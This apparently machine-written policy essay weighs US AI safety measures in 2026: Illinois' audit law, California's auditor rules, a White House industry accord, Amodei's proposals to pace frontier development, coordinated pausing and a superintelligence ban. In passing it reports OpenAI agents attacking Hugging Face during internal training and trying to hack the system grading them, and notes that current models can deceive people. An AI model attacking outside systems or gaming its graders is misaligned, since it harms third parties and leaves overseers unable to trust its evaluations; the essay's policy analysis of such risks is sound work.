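The evidence that such audits reduce risk is weak, partly because Illinois' law is the first of its kind in the United States. Thezvi notes that the major developers already test their models with outside help before release, and doubts that either tests or audits will have "teeth". Rosenbacke and colleagues add that outside evaluators can generally warn a developer but can't stop it.

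Supporters reply that a company has an interest in believing its own model is safe. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, made this argument for independent auditors when she said that industry can't "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The OpenAI incident gives her some support, since an audit revealed what the engineers had missed. It gives less support to an annual audit, which could easily have come months too late. An advocate might therefore prefer outside evaluators who work inside the company all year.

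California has a milder alternative in SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that these laws regulate who may audit AI systems but don't require developers to have an audit. Auditors will have to register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest, and a developer that hires one may reduce its legal liability. California thus offers an incentive instead of compelling developers as Illinois does, much like the city that pays tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment. The incentive is as effective as compulsion only if the developers who most need an audit choose to have one, and careless companies are probably the least likely to do so.

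### Could the White House accord replace the audits?

Opponents of binding audits can point to another alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will also bring in an independent auditor or evaluator and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed.

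As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is voluntary, whereas Illinois' law is binding:

| | Illinois' SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Nobody by law, though six companies have promised one |
| How often | Every year | No schedule |
| Results | The law sets rules for publishing them | No commitment to publish |
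| Penalty for refusing | Up to $3 million per violation | None |
| Start | 2028 | September 2026 |

The accord is the less restrictive of the two. Its early start is an advantage, because a company that keeps its promise will have had an audit before Illinois requires one. But the accord's gaps make it easier to satisfy with a poor audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies say they will meet to agree on standards.

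In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar promise, to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. According to thezvi, both have given evaluators some of that access but not all of it, partly to protect their intellectual property. The accord also leaves out companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft, which develops its own models and has published a draft code of conduct for them.

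Nobody yet has enough evidence to call the accord equally effective. Anyone who offers it as the milder alternative should provide that evidence, just as Allen and Selgelid ask of people who claim that education would work as well as a ban. Audits by the six companies before 2028 could supply it, if the companies publish enough for outsiders to judge the quality of the audits.

If all six companies obtained thorough audits every year, the test would favour the accord, but only narrowly. Illinois would be requiring them to do what they already did, and the law would add only some paperwork, fees and the risk of a fine for a technical breach. The law would mainly burden companies that broke the promise or never made it, and the accord does not protect the public in those cases.

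The lack of a law doesn't guarantee that the government will leave developers alone, either. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. A company might find a published audit rule less restrictive than case-by-case decisions by officials.

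### Slowing the frontier together

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. thezvi emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down now. Both sides can accept this request fairly easily, because developing the tools does not limit any developer's freedom or delay any treatment. An opponent may still fear that a government with such tools will be tempted to use them.

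Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He said that pacing means companies taking enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming that they have, and does not mean halting training.

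In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but the speed limits were still only proposed.

Those limits would burden frontier developers directly. An opponent can say that they restrict research itself, which is more serious than a duty to publish or to admit an auditor, and that patients would wait longer for new medicines. Amodei knows the harm such delays can do, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An advocate would say that the companies are the ones infringing on others, by racing each other to develop AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the companies of "gambling with our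 lives".

Amodei suggests that slowing might gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. Even if the technology would end all death, a one-year delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, twice the threshold for a six-month examination. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If the chance is 10%, a one-year delay would have to remove about 8% of that risk to save lives on balance, and a two-year delay about 15%.

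Whether a delay would achieve that depends on what researchers did with the time. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he expects researchers to learn a lot from studying them. If he is wrong, a delay would postpone the cures and leave the danger about the same.

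Opponents have at least two milder alternatives to a general slowdown. Elon Musk suggested that companies could continue their research but withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would help against criminals who misuse a released model, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because they did so during internal training and tests.

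*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a more targeted option. A developer would pause certain research whenever its model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told about the failure and would pause certain work too. Nobody would have to slow down until a model failed, so this is less restrictive than a standing speed limit. It protects people as well as a speed limit would only if the tests are reliable, and OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system grading them.

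An advocate looking for a safer option can propose a complete stop, but under the advocate's version of the test, the stop must still deliver comparable benefits. It can't do that if the benefits come from more capable models.

Rivals who don't slow down are the main problem for Amodei's plan. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, yet all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a company that paused alone could lose years of work without making the world safer.

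This objection is about effectiveness, since a slowdown that doesn't make people safer fails the test however lightly it burdens developers. China makes the objection harder to answer. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

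Supporters reply that the plan is designed to solve this problem, since companies would slow down together. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would also restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect models from theft. Thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions anyway. That depends on how far behind Chinese developers are, which could change within months.

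The prisoner's dilemma also weakens the complaint about coercion. A company that wants to slow down but would lose ground by doing so alone may welcome a law that also binds its competitors. Such a law would hardly infringe that company's liberty, because it would enforce a choice the company had already made. A smaller developer that wanted to catch up would have a much stronger complaint, since the leaders would have asked for a rule that protected their lead.

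### A ban on superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would go much further than Amodei. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Turning Point USA reported more than 29,000 signatures soon after publication, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A later newsletter from the Center for AI Safety put the number above 50,000. The statement is a petition with no legal force and does not specify who would enforce the ban or how.

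The definition of superintelligence determines whom the ban would burden. Under Bostrom's definition, the ban would affect the few companies trying to build it. But in September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. A legislature that used the term to mean AI in general could ban ordinary software by accident.

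An opponent of a ban on superintelligence would say that it infringes the freedom to pursue a whole line of research and could deprive everyone of cures. The milder alternatives are a slowdown, or a rule that lets companies deploy a system once it meets safety standards. An advocate would say that the infringement is building something that might kill everyone, and that the safer alternative is to seek the same cures with narrower AI systems. If narrow systems worked as well, the advocate's version of the test would rule out superintelligence. Otherwise, the advocate would have to argue that the benefits aren't worth the danger, which is a question of proportionality.

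The two conditions also determine which alternatives qualify. If scientists all agreed that a particular superintelligence was safe but most people still did not want it, the ban would stay in place. Signatories who take both conditions seriously want public consent as well as safety, so for them a safety standard can be an equally effective alternative only if it also gives the public a say. An opponent concerned only with safety would regard the ban as excessive once scientists agreed that the system was safe.

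Enforcement is the hardest practical problem for a ban on superintelligence. If careful companies obeyed the ban and a secret government project ignored it, the people least likely to make superintelligence safe might build it first. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Supporters can reply that training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which a country would struggle to hide. Rivals have also accepted inspections before, as in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors onto each other's missile sites. This reply is reasonable as long as superintelligence requires very large data centres, but much weaker if better algorithms make smaller ones sufficient.

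### Facts, targets and baselines

The two sides' disagreements change as the measures become stricter:

| Measure | Opponent's milder alternative | Advocate's safer alternative | What could change a verdict | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Voluntary publication | Disclosure that outsiders check | Whether the reports reveal things companies would have kept quiet | Facts |
| SB 315 | Voluntary audits, including those under the accord | Evaluators inside the company all year | Whether companies get equally good audits without a legal duty | Facts |
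| Coordinated slowing | Withholding releases, or pausing after failed tests | A complete stop | Whether rivals slow too, and whether the extra time makes models safer | Facts and targets |
| Ban on superintelligence | Slowing, or safety standards for deployment | Narrower AI systems | Whether narrow AI gives the same benefits, and whether countries can detect secret projects | Targets and baselines |

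The two sides come closest on SB 53 because it restricts developers little and the people who will use their models hardly at all. An opponent could accept it after seeing that voluntary reports leave out important dangers. An advocate could accept it as sufficient if developers fixed the problems that the reports revealed. Both sides also have similar questions about audits, although someone who objects to any new state coercion may reject SB 315 even if the audits work.

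Better evidence would do less to settle the dispute over a ban. An opponent whose baseline is a world without state coercion thinks the government must justify stopping the research, while a signatory whose baseline is the world before anyone tried to build superintelligence thinks the companies must justify continuing it. Proof that inspectors could detect every secret project would resolve the objection about enforcement, but the opponent could still say the state has no right to impose the ban.

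People can also share a baseline and disagree about the target. Amodei and the signatories both think developers must justify the danger they create. Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to zero but believes good choices can make it very small. The signatories want scientific consensus and public support before anyone proceeds. Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, he and the signatories disagree mainly about whether a ban is feasible. If not, they disagree about how large the risk is or how much risk the benefits justify.
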